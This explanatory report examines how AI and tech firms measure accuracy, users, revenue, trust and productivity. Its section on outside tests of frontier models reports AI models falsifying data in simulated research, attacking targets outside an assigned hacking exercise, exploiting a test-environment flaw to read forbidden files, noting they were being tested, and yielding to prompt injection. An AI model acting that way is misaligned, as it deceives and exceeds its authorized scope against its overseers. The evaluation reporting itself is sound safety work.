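Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found a likely reason for the high scores. The older model's AUC was 0.87 when they used predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they used only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they used only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of the apparent accuracy came from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, and a prediction is of little use by then.

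SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, advertised 97% accuracy. The New York City Comptroller's 2024 audit of the police department's contract found that officers confirmed a shooting after 8% to 20% of alerts in the months it sampled. In June 2023, police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded, and couldn't determine whether the other 771 were shootings.

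The two figures can both be right because they use different counting rules. SoundThinking's 97% relied on police to report errors, so an alert that nobody disputed counted as correct. The company rejected the audit and argued that officers can fail to find shell casings or witnesses after a real shooting. That is true, so the June figures are consistent with gunfire causing anywhere from 13% to 95% of alerts. The comptroller's figure is still a good guide to how often an alert leads officers to a confirmed shooting. He recommended that the city not renew the contract without a fuller evaluation, but the police department extended it for three years that December.

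Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was 98% accurate. In a 2025 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, which is close to chance. Workado had said the tool was trained on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the commission alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. The tool may have scored well on academic abstracts, but most customers wanted to check other kinds of text. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The final order, from August 2025, bars it from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

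In the last case, no outsider published a competing measurement. Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes patients' records for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. (A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact.) In 2024, the Texas Attorney General alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had represented its rate accurately. It settled without paying a penalty and agreed that if it advertises such figures, it will either explain how it defines and calculates them or have an independent auditor verify them.

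Under the rule of three, a company would need to find no severe errors in about 300,000 summaries to support a rate below 1 per 100,000, using a checking method that would catch any severe error. If reviewers noticed only half of the severe errors, it would need about 600,000 summaries. The settlement didn't establish how often the software made such errors.

### Outside tests of frontier models

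In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results that August. Each relaxed some of its safeguards for the other. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than Claude models did, while OpenAI's o3 generally behaved as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own reasoning models declined far less often and made more errors.

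The second finding shows how much an accuracy score depends on how unanswered questions are treated. If one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 6 wrong, and another answers 90 and gets 18 wrong, both are wrong in 20% of their answers, but the second is wrong on three times as many questions. The same trade-off appears in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

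The exchange was valuable because each lab chose its own tests for a rival's models. But the two labs share an interest in being seen as responsible, and all the models they tested are now several generations old.

More recent outside tests include three of GPT-6 Astra. In one, Gray Swan, a security company, tested resistance to prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a file contains hidden instructions for the model. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks and Sol resisted 96.23%, so the share of attacks that succeeded fell by 94%. Gray Swan estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol, a fall of 69%. Both tests found a large improvement, but Astra looks much less secure in Gray Swan's, largely because an attacker had 15 chances.

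Apollo found a similar improvement in honesty. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo had only three days for testing, and Astra often mentioned being tested, so Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got the least flattering result using a different simulation, in which the model appeared to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

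AISI's result shows that OpenAI's zero can't be extended to similar situations, as OpenAI had also warned. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different temptations. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacked only because it believed the environment was simulated, the 12% would overstate the danger.

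Findings from the research organization METR were consistent with Anthropic's judgment that its Mythos 5.1 model posed a low risk of dangerously speeding up AI research. Another outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to access. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and reported it.

All these 2026 results appear in the developers' own system cards. Brundage and colleagues warn that when outsiders rely on a developer for access, the developer can influence the timing and scope of the tests and whether the results are published. OpenAI deserves credit for including AISI's findings, which complicate its claim that Astra is better at staying within its authorized scope. Readers still can't tell whether either company left out other outside tests.

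## Counting users, customers and revenue

OpenAI explains many of its safety tests in system cards but says much less about its best-known adoption figure, the number of people who use ChatGPT each week. That number passed 1.2 billion in late 2026. Investors and advertisers rely on it, and journalists used an earlier figure to convert OpenAI's percentages of users showing distress into numbers of people.

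### Who counts as a user

The loosest measure of adoption is a running total, such as the number of accounts ever opened, because it goes up even if most people try a product once and leave. Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025) quotes Sam Altman as saying that four million developers "have built with OpenAI". That total would include a developer who tried OpenAI's tools once in 2023 and gave up.

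Weekly active users are the accounts or people that a company counts as having used a product at least once in a week. Monthly active users are counted the same way over a month. In both measures, someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe counts the same as someone who works with it all day.

Converting between weekly and monthly counts requires knowing how many people are counted in more than one week, as with OpenAI's distress figures. A monthly count can be from one to over four times the average weekly count. In October 2025 Google reported 650 million monthly users of its Gemini app, while OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT. Gemini's weekly figure could have been from about 150 million to 650 million, so ChatGPT's lead was probably larger than the reported figures suggested.

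A company usually can't see people, only accounts and devices. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot in a week:

- 850 of them log in, and 150 of those use both a work account and a personal one, which makes 1,000 accounts.
- The other 150 use it without logging in, and 50 of those use both a phone and a laptop, which makes 200 devices.
- Automated programs run another 40 accounts.

The company would count 1,240 users, 24% more than the actual 1,000. If an employer then gave work accounts to 100 more of these people, and they moved some of their questions there, the count would rise to 1,340 even though no more people were using the model or asking more questions. The count can also be too low, because a family sharing one login counts as one user, and people who reach a model through another company's app may not count at all.

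OpenAI's fullest public account of how it counts users is in a footnote to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists. OpenAI counted logged-in users by email address and logged-out users by browser cookie, a small file that lets a website recognize a returning browser. *How People Use ChatGPT* acknowledges that this somewhat overcounts people, because some have two email addresses, use two devices or clear their cookies, but it doesn't estimate by how much. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether it still counts this way.

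OpenAI regularly publishes data on how people use ChatGPT through a program called Signals, which it describes as a reference point for policymakers, researchers and journalists (OpenAI, 2026). Signals reports the share of messages from each age group, the share about work, and a ranking of countries by messages per person. It covers only consumer use and excludes users who say they are under 18 or who have opted out of having their data used for training. The data are useful for studying what people do with ChatGPT, but they don't include a total that outsiders could compare with the headline number.

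### ChatGPT's path to 1.2 billion

ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in February 2025. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* tracks its growth from then to October of that year. In July 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported from internal company figures that ChatGPT was close to one billion weekly users, a milestone OpenAI had hoped to reach by the end of 2025. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item from December 3, 2026, reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users, citing Bloomberg's coverage of a press briefing.

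| Date | Users | What the figure covered |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 400 million | ChatGPT, weekly |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | ChatGPT, weekly |
| August 2025 | 700 million | ChatGPT, weekly |
| October 2025 | More than 800 million | ChatGPT, weekly |
| February 2026 | More than 900 million | ChatGPT, weekly |
| July 2026 | Nearly 1 billion | ChatGPT, weekly |
| July 31, 2026 | More than 1 billion | "Active users" of all OpenAI products |
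| August 31, 2026 | More than 1 billion | ChatGPT, weekly |
| September 29, 2026 | 1.2 billion | "Collective" weekly users |
| December 3, 2026 | More than 1.2 billion | ChatGPT, weekly |

The product being counted changed over time. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) explains that the July 31 figure covered all of OpenAI's services, including Codex. OpenAI's statement said "active users" without giving a time period. A month later, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) gave one billion as the number of weekly users in a passage about ChatGPT's free tier. ChatGPT alone may well have passed a billion by then, since it was so close in July.

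ChatGPT's growth appears to have slowed and then sped up. It gained about 50 million weekly users a month from February to October 2025, but only about 20 million a month from then until July 2026. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users two months later, up from "more than 1 billion" in July. If the July figure was only just over 1 billion, ChatGPT gained about 100 million weekly users a month over those two months, five times the rate from October to July.

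New products could explain an increase that large, but so could a change in what was counted, such as adding Codex users to the "collective" total. "More than 1 billion" could also have meant 1.1 billion. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing monthly figures that all use the same counting rule. The overall rise is much better supported than its timing, because errors such as duplicate accounts would have had to grow enormously to make a flat user count look like a threefold increase.

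Paying users are harder to inflate, since a second account costs money. In February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. The December briefing gave a figure of over 100 million paying users, about 8% of the weekly total. That is a rise of roughly 70% if the figure includes business users, or a doubling if it covers only consumers.

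### Assistants inside other products

Google, Meta and Microsoft can add an assistant to products that billions of people already use. Their executives have given investors these figures:

| Company and date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google, July 2025 | 2 billion a month | Users of AI Overviews, the summaries above some Google search results |
| Google, October 2025 | 650 million a month | Users of the Gemini app |
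| Meta, May 2025 | 1 billion a month | Users of Meta AI across its apps |
| Microsoft, October 2025 | 900 million a month | Users of AI features in any Microsoft product |
| Microsoft, October 2025 | 150 million a month | Users of its Copilot assistants |
| Microsoft, January 2026 | 15 million | Paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software |

These figures are all monthly, so none is directly comparable with ChatGPT's weekly count. The products also require very different amounts of effort from the user. Someone has to open the Gemini app on purpose, but anyone who searches Google may get an AI Overview without asking for one. Meta AI is in between, because Meta built it into the search bars of WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, so someone looking for a friend can end up using it.

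Microsoft's three figures are the best example, because the largest is 60 times the smallest. The 900 million figure is the number of people Microsoft's AI reaches, and the 15 million figure is the number of licenses employers bought. The license count is closer to what most people mean by adoption, but it leaves out everyone who uses a free Copilot.

Bundling can also make a feature's user count jump. OpenAI first offered web search in ChatGPT only to paying users, then opened it to free accounts in December 2024 and to logged-out visitors in February 2025. In the European Union, ChatGPT search averaged about 11 million monthly users in the six months to October 2024 and about 120 million in the six months to September 2025. Many of the new search users had probably already been using ChatGPT.

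### Seats, companies and tokens

A paid seat is a license for one employee. Seat counts are good evidence of sales but not of use, because an employer that buys 10,000 seats pays for all of them even if only 2,000 people log in. A seller can also raise its seat count by offering employers a discount for covering their whole workforce. To measure use, a buyer would need the share of seats active each week, which the seller can see but seldom publishes.

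Claims about the share of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the US by revenue, that use a product can be even weaker. In August 2023, OpenAI announced that teams in over 80% of these companies had adopted ChatGPT. According to a footnote, this figure counted companies with registered accounts linked to a corporate email domain, so one employee's account could be enough for a company to be counted.

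A rule like that almost automatically produces a high share among large employers. Suppose each employee independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having signed up with a work address. A company with 50,000 employees would average five such accounts, and by the Poisson formula its chance of having none would be e^(−5), or 0.7%. More than 99% of companies that size would count as adopters, although only 0.01% of their employees had an account. A stricter measure, such as the share of companies where at least a tenth of the staff use the product weekly, would be much more informative.

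AI companies also report how many tokens their models process. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of an English word. According to Tech.eu, OpenAI's service for developers processed 300 million tokens a minute in 2023 and over 6 billion in October 2025, a 20-fold rise, while the number of developers doubled. OpenAI has since reported more than 15 billion tokens a minute.

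Token counts reflect heavy use that user counts miss, but they also rise when models use more tokens for the same job. If an older model answers a question in 500 tokens and a newer one writes 4,500 tokens of reasoning before an answer of the same length, the newer model produces ten times as many tokens. Coding agents add more by rereading the same files at every step. Token counts are therefore a better measure of computing work than of how many tasks people get done.

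### Run-rate revenue

Revenue is in some ways the best evidence of adoption, because it shows that people outside the company find the product worth paying for. However, it excludes free users and depends on price. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its low-cost model, by 80%. Customers would have to use Luna five times as much to keep OpenAI's revenue from it level, so revenue could fall even if use increased greatly.

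Fast-growing companies often quote run-rate revenue, which is recent sales multiplied up to a full year. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes a formula for Anthropic's version that Reuters Breakingviews obtained from an unnamed source:

run-rate revenue = 13 × usage sales in the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription sales

Usage sales are those for which customers pay by the amount they use. Sales over 28 days can be annualized by multiplying by 13, because 13 such periods make 364 days. For example, $3 billion of usage sales in 28 days and $500 million of monthly subscriptions give annualized revenue of 13 × $3 billion + 12 × $0.5 billion, or $45 billion.

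The formula assumes that the next year will look like the last four weeks. If a customer spends $100 million on a single job during those four weeks, the run rate goes up by $1.3 billion, even if the customer never returns. Growth also makes the run rate differ from annual sales. If sales grow 10% a month, the run rate is 60% higher than sales over the past year, but only about half of sales over the next year if the growth continues.

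The newer the product, the larger the gap between a run rate and money received. OpenAI said that its trial of advertising in ChatGPT reached more than $100 million of annualized revenue in under six weeks. At a steady rate of $100 million a year, the trial would have earned about $12 million in six weeks, and less if it built up to that rate. By the end of August 2026, less than 200 days after launch, advertising had reached an annualized $1 billion. Even at that rate from the first day, it would have earned at most about $550 million.

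Readers can check Anthropic's run rates against its later accounts. Willison collected the company's own statements, and *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (Axios, 2026) gives the August figure. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) report the quarterly revenue from Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing. The figure for late 2025 is the year's revenue minus that of the first nine months.

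| Quarter | Revenue | Revenue × 4 | Run rate announced or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | $2.0 billion | $8.2 billion | About $9 billion at the end of December |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $18.9 billion | More than $30 billion in early April |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $46.2 billion | More than $47 billion in May |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $67.8 billion | More than $65 billion in August |

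The run rates are consistent with actual revenue. Those for May and August, in the middle of their quarters, are within 5% of four times the actual revenue for those quarters. The April figure looks high compared with first-quarter revenue because sales were growing so fast, but second-quarter revenue supports it.

Anthropic's actual revenue in the twelve months to September 2026 was about $35 billion, little more than half of the run rate reported that August. The quarterly accounts also show that growth slowed from 144% between the first and second quarters to 47% between the second and third, which a single run rate can't show.

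### OpenAI's missing $20 billion

In September 2026, several news outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. In October, The Irish Times reported a lower figure of $50 billion in *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the two figures treated sales through partners differently, so the lower figure did not mean that OpenAI had lost customers.

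If a customer pays $100 for an AI model through a cloud provider that keeps $20, Anthropic's method records $100 in revenue and a $20 expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, which would be $80 here. Usage and the amount the developer keeps are the same under both methods, but Anthropic's makes revenue 25% higher. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, under which the correct treatment depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product.

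The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. It was the better number for that comparison. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, which is 36% more than OpenAI's $50 billion but about the same as the restated $70 billion. Fortune (2026) had warned in August that the two companies might calculate their run rates differently.

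The $70 billion figure should not have circulated without its label. Readers who compared it with OpenAI's earlier figures would have seen growth that came partly from the change of method, and those who compared September's figure with October's would have mistakenly seen a collapse.

### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a prospectus, called a Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic filed one on October 26, 2026, and updated it on November 2. A prospectus is stronger evidence than a blog post because investors can sue over material misstatements in it. But the SEC doesn't vouch for the contents, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

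US rules require an independent accounting firm to audit the annual accounts in such a filing. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Its accounts for the first nine months of 2026, which show $33.2 billion of revenue, are unaudited. About 87% of the revenue Anthropic has reported since it began selling its models was therefore unaudited when it asked the public to invest. This is normal for a company growing very fast, and the next annual audit should cover those nine months.

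The prospectus also contains measures of adoption that aren't part of the financial statements, so an ordinary audit of the accounts doesn't cover them. One is the number of large customers. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 in revenue over the previous twelve months, including more than 1,900 that had brought in over $1 million and about 250 that had brought in over $10 million. Tully (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that 950 customers had met the $100,000 threshold a year earlier.

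The number of customers spending more than $100,000 can rise by 11,000 without the company gaining 11,000 new customers, because existing customers join the group when their spending passes that threshold. The prospectus reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which suggests that this happened often. Net revenue retention usually means what last year's customers spend now as a percentage of what they spent then, counting any who left as zero and excluding new customers. On that definition, last year's customers now spend nine times as much in total, and a customer whose spending grew at that rate would have gone from $20,000 to $180,000.

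These measures are still much better than a share of the Fortune 500, because they count only customers that spend a stated amount in a stated period. A reader would also want to know whether a corporation whose divisions buy separately counts once or several times, and how Anthropic counts customers that buy through a cloud provider.

The prospectus also includes Run-Rate Revenue, but the latest figure was blank in the November 2 version. Other measures describe finances rather than adoption. Anthropic's "compute efficiency" divides revenue by the cost of computing, and its adjusted profit margin excludes the cost of paying staff in shares. Companies can define such measures as they like, so it helps to read the definitions before comparing rivals.

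### Official counts and surveys

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU every six months. All of them must count everyone who engages with the service, registered or not, and avoid counting the same person twice for using both the website and the app. Providers may leave out bots they can identify without extra tracking.

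The 120 million figure for ChatGPT search comes from one of these disclosures. It is over a quarter of the EU's population, so a worldwide count in the high hundreds of millions for ChatGPT at that time is quite believable. Because the figure covers only search, it is probably lower than the number of Europeans using ChatGPT.

OpenAI produced this count itself, but it had a different incentive. A service with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU can face much stricter obligations, so a company has a reason to count cautiously for regulators and generously for investors. When the two kinds of figure broadly agree, they are more convincing than either alone.

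Surveys can measure adoption without relying on AI companies' own figures. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In figures reported in December 2026, a quarter said yes. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, and that 16% used it daily.

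The Census Bureau's survey of businesses and a survey of employees can report different rates of AI use and both be right. Suppose there are 100 businesses, of which 10 have 500 employees each and 90 have 10 each. All the large ones and 15 of the small ones use AI, so the Census Bureau would report 25%. But those 25 businesses employ 5,150 of the 5,900 workers. If 60% of those 5,150 workers use AI, and no one else does, a survey of employees would report 52%.

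The time periods also differ. Someone who used a chatbot twice in the past year counts toward Gallup's 53%, but may not have used it in a given two-week period. Counting only daily users would cut Gallup's total by more than two thirds.

Each survey has its own bias. The person who answers for a business may not know that employees are using free chatbots, which would make the Census figure too low. Employees may not realize that a feature in their software is AI, or may overstate their use if their managers encourage it. Wording can matter as much as the sample. The Census Bureau used to ask only about AI used in producing goods or services, and the reported share rose sharply after the bureau broadened the question in late 2025 to include any business function.

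Neither survey can confirm a company's user count, because both cover all AI products and only use at work in one country. They are a useful corrective to claims about the Fortune 500. If nearly every large company has adopted AI but only 16% of employees use it daily, most of the workforce has yet to make it a habit. (Whether those who do use it trust it or benefit from it is a separate matter.)

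### Card spending and web traffic

Records of payments and web visits come out faster than surveys and don't depend on anyone's memory. Ramp, which provides company credit cards, publishes the share of its US business customers that pay for AI products. In the fall of 2025 that share was about 44%, more than four times the rate in the Census survey at the time. Ramp's customers are more likely than the average business to be young technology companies, which would raise the figure, though free tools and AI bought as part of a larger cloud bill are harder to see in card records, which would lower it. The trend is more reliable than the level, as long as Ramp's mix of customers stays similar.

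Web-traffic companies estimate visits partly from panels of people whose browsing they can observe. These estimates are useful for comparing rival products because they measure each one in the same way, unlike the AI companies' own counts. But the panels may not represent all users, and visits to a website miss people who use an assistant inside WhatsApp or an office program. Visits also outnumber visitors, since one person can visit 30 times a month.

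OpenAI has said in its publicity that ChatGPT had six times as many monthly web visits and mobile sessions as the next largest AI app, and that people spent four times as long on ChatGPT as on the next largest app and four times as long as on "all others combined". Taken literally, the two claims about time can both be true only if people spend almost no time on the third-largest app or any smaller one. OpenAI may have meant all the others apart from the next largest, in which case people would spend only twice as long on ChatGPT as on all its rivals together.

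## Trust, satisfaction and time saved

Companies often conflate five different things: using a system, being satisfied with it, reporting trust in it, relying on it without checking, and benefiting from it. Each can occur without the next, so a large user count doesn't show that people like a product, trust it or benefit from it.

An employee whose company requires a chatbot for customer emails is a user, even if they dislike it and rewrite every draft. People can also be satisfied with a system they don't trust. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a case study on climate change, 62% of the scientists were satisfied with the report they had produced with AI's help. None of them fully trusted the AI, and 31% didn't trust it at all. (The percentages suggest that only 13 people answered.)

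People's stated trust in an AI system may not match how they use it. Someone who says they trust a translation app may still ask a colleague to check its version of a contract, while someone who says they distrust it may send its translation unread because the deadline is in an hour. Stated trust also depends on the task. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) found that 54% of US vehicle owners had high trust in self-driving vehicles for picking up food, but only 31% did for transporting children.

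Relying on a bad tool can do harm. A teacher who believed Workado's advertising might have failed students based on its AI detector, which was allegedly little better than chance on general-purpose text. People can also benefit from a system without using it, as a cyclist does when a robotaxi avoids a crash that a human driver would have caused.

### Who answers a company's survey

Waymo advertises more than 20 million rides and a 93% satisfaction rate on its home page. A footnote defines the rate as the share of ratings to date that were four or five stars. The rate therefore counts ratings instead of people, and people who enjoy the service take more rides that they can rate.

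Suppose 100 people try a robotaxi and rate every ride. Of these, 57 like it, take ten rides each and always give five stars. The other 43 dislike it, give two stars and never return. The company would have 570 good ratings out of 613, or 93%, even though 43% of riders disliked the service. Nothing suggests that Waymo's riders are this divided, but the published rate doesn't rule it out. The share of first rides rated four or five stars would be more informative.

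An average "to date" also responds slowly to change. MediaPost's *Co-Piloting Driverless Waymo Offers Different Perspective* cites the same 93% figure from when Waymo had completed just over 10 million rides. If riders rated a similar share of rides throughout, the next 10 million must also have averaged about 93%, so satisfaction held up as the service grew. But if the share of good ratings dropped to 80% over the million rides after that, the overall figure would fall only to 92.4%.

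A satisfaction rate depends on which riders give ratings and how many stars count as satisfied. Digital Trends reported on leaked early ratings in which 47% of Waymo's San Francisco rides got fewer than five stars. Most of those riders were Waymo employees, and one said the company encouraged them to be frank. Some of the 47% presumably got four stars, which Waymo now counts as satisfied.

An outside survey, JD Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024), also found that riders were happy, with robotaxi riders rating their experience 8.53 out of 10 on average. Waymo's figure probably describes its riders' experience reasonably well.

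*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), OpenAI's survey of scientists, reports that 98% of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. The survey covers scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers, so it mostly misses those who tried ChatGPT and gave up on it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) adds that 250 people answered, and that the question asked them to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI. Their answers are forecasts, so they don't show that AI has already sped up discovery.

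Wording can also push answers in a company's favor. A company that asks "How much time did our assistant save you this week?" assumes that it saved some. It would be more neutral to ask whether the work took more time, less time or about the same.

### Waymo's riders and the general public

The general public is much warier of driverless cars than Waymo's customers are. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 71% said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). In a 2025 survey by the motoring organization AAA, 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it, and six in ten said they would be afraid (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*).

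These results are consistent with Waymo's 93%. Only 5% of the adults in Pew's survey had ever ridden in a driverless car, so nearly everyone was answering without having tried one. Pew also asked how comfortable people would be, whereas Waymo asks how a particular ride went, and someone can give a ride five stars despite having been a little nervous. Even among people who had ridden, only 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who hadn't.

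The public figure also depends on the cutoff, and a headline could truthfully put the share of Americans who are comfortable at either 7% or about a quarter. Pew found that 7% of adults would be extremely or very comfortable and another 16% somewhat comfortable, for a total of 23%. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car*, which surveyed 8,567 adults in February and March 2026, found a similar share, 24.7%, at least somewhat comfortable riding alone.

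In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 72% of past robotaxi riders said they would feel comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of everyone else. Riding may make people trust the cars more, but people who already felt comfortable were also more likely to take a ride in the first place. About 7% of adults had ridden, so if riding had changed nobody's mind, comfortable people would have to have been about eight times as likely to ride as uncomfortable people. That would be a strong selection effect, but not an implausible one, since adults aged 25 to 44 were over ten times as likely to have ridden as those 65 and older.

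Both explanations are probably partly right. A company could estimate how much each contributes by offering free rides to a random half of a group of people who had never ridden before, then surveying both halves, including anyone who turned the offer down.

Low use doesn't necessarily mean distrust, either. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents had recently used a driverless ride service, and that most were skeptical of its safety. But LAist notes that Waymo didn't yet serve most of the county or any major airport, and that people there overwhelmingly drive themselves. Opinions of a service and willingness to use it can even move in opposite directions. In 2026, YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that impressions of the company had worsened while more people would consider using it.

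Neither public distrust nor customer satisfaction is a good measure of how safe a system is. In *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found that drivers' comfort with robotaxis declined over those years. For most of that time, Waymo was building up a record of crash rates well below those of human drivers.

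### Developers who felt faster but were slower

Riders can tell whether they enjoyed a trip, but judging how much time an AI tool saves is harder because it requires knowing how long the same work would have taken without it.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested such judgments in a randomized trial at METR. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then allowed AI on some tasks and banned it on the others, nearly always by a simulated coin flip. They calculated the effect as

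change in time = average time with AI allowed / average time with AI banned − 1

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts a 38% cut.

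Suppose a task would take 100 minutes without AI and takes 119 with it. A developer who thinks AI saved 20% must believe the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it. The developers weren't bad at judging their work in general, since they predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged how long the tasks they did with AI would have taken without it.

Several things probably slowed the developers down. The projects were large and old, and the developers knew them far better than the AI did. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Some also said working with AI took less effort, which might be why it felt faster, though the evidence for that is unclear. Less effort is a real benefit, but the developers thought they were saving time.

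Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing from this setting, and said that people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code might well be faster with AI. In an earlier randomized trial, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI features cut their time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval.

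The developers in METR's 2025 study mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are many generations old, so the result doesn't describe current tools. The study still shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38% faster to 9% slower for the first group and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the second, so neither result is clearly different from zero.

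METR considers these estimates unreliable because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers refused to take part, since they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was banned. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

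A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% on each of 60 tasks and by 50% on each of the other 40, an overall saving of 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 50% = 23%. If the developer submits only the first 60, the trial will measure a saving of 5%.

Unlike company surveys, which tend to lose the people who like a product least, METR's trial lost the developers who liked AI most. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. That is reasonable, but we can't tell from the refusals how much larger it was, because they are evidence of what developers believed about AI, and such beliefs had proved very wrong in the first trial.

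Paying developers more would help with recruitment. METR is also considering assigning each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none. That would stop developers from picking tasks to suit the rules, but even fewer might agree to take part.

### Scientists who report saving seven hours a week

In September 2026, Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published a much more favorable figure. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) report that scientists save nearly seven hours a week by using AI. The figure is based on self-reports from a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK, not on measured hours.

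The seven-hour average covers only scientists who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). If a fifth of the scientists had saved nothing, for example, the average for everyone would be 5.6 hours. Hall (2026) points out in *AI is giving scientists more ideas than they can test* that the researchers recruited through online panels, which may have overrepresented frequent AI users.

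Of the scientists who save time using AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking its outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. It isn't clear whether the average saving of seven hours already accounts for this. If it doesn't, someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of that on checking has a net saving of about five and a quarter hours.

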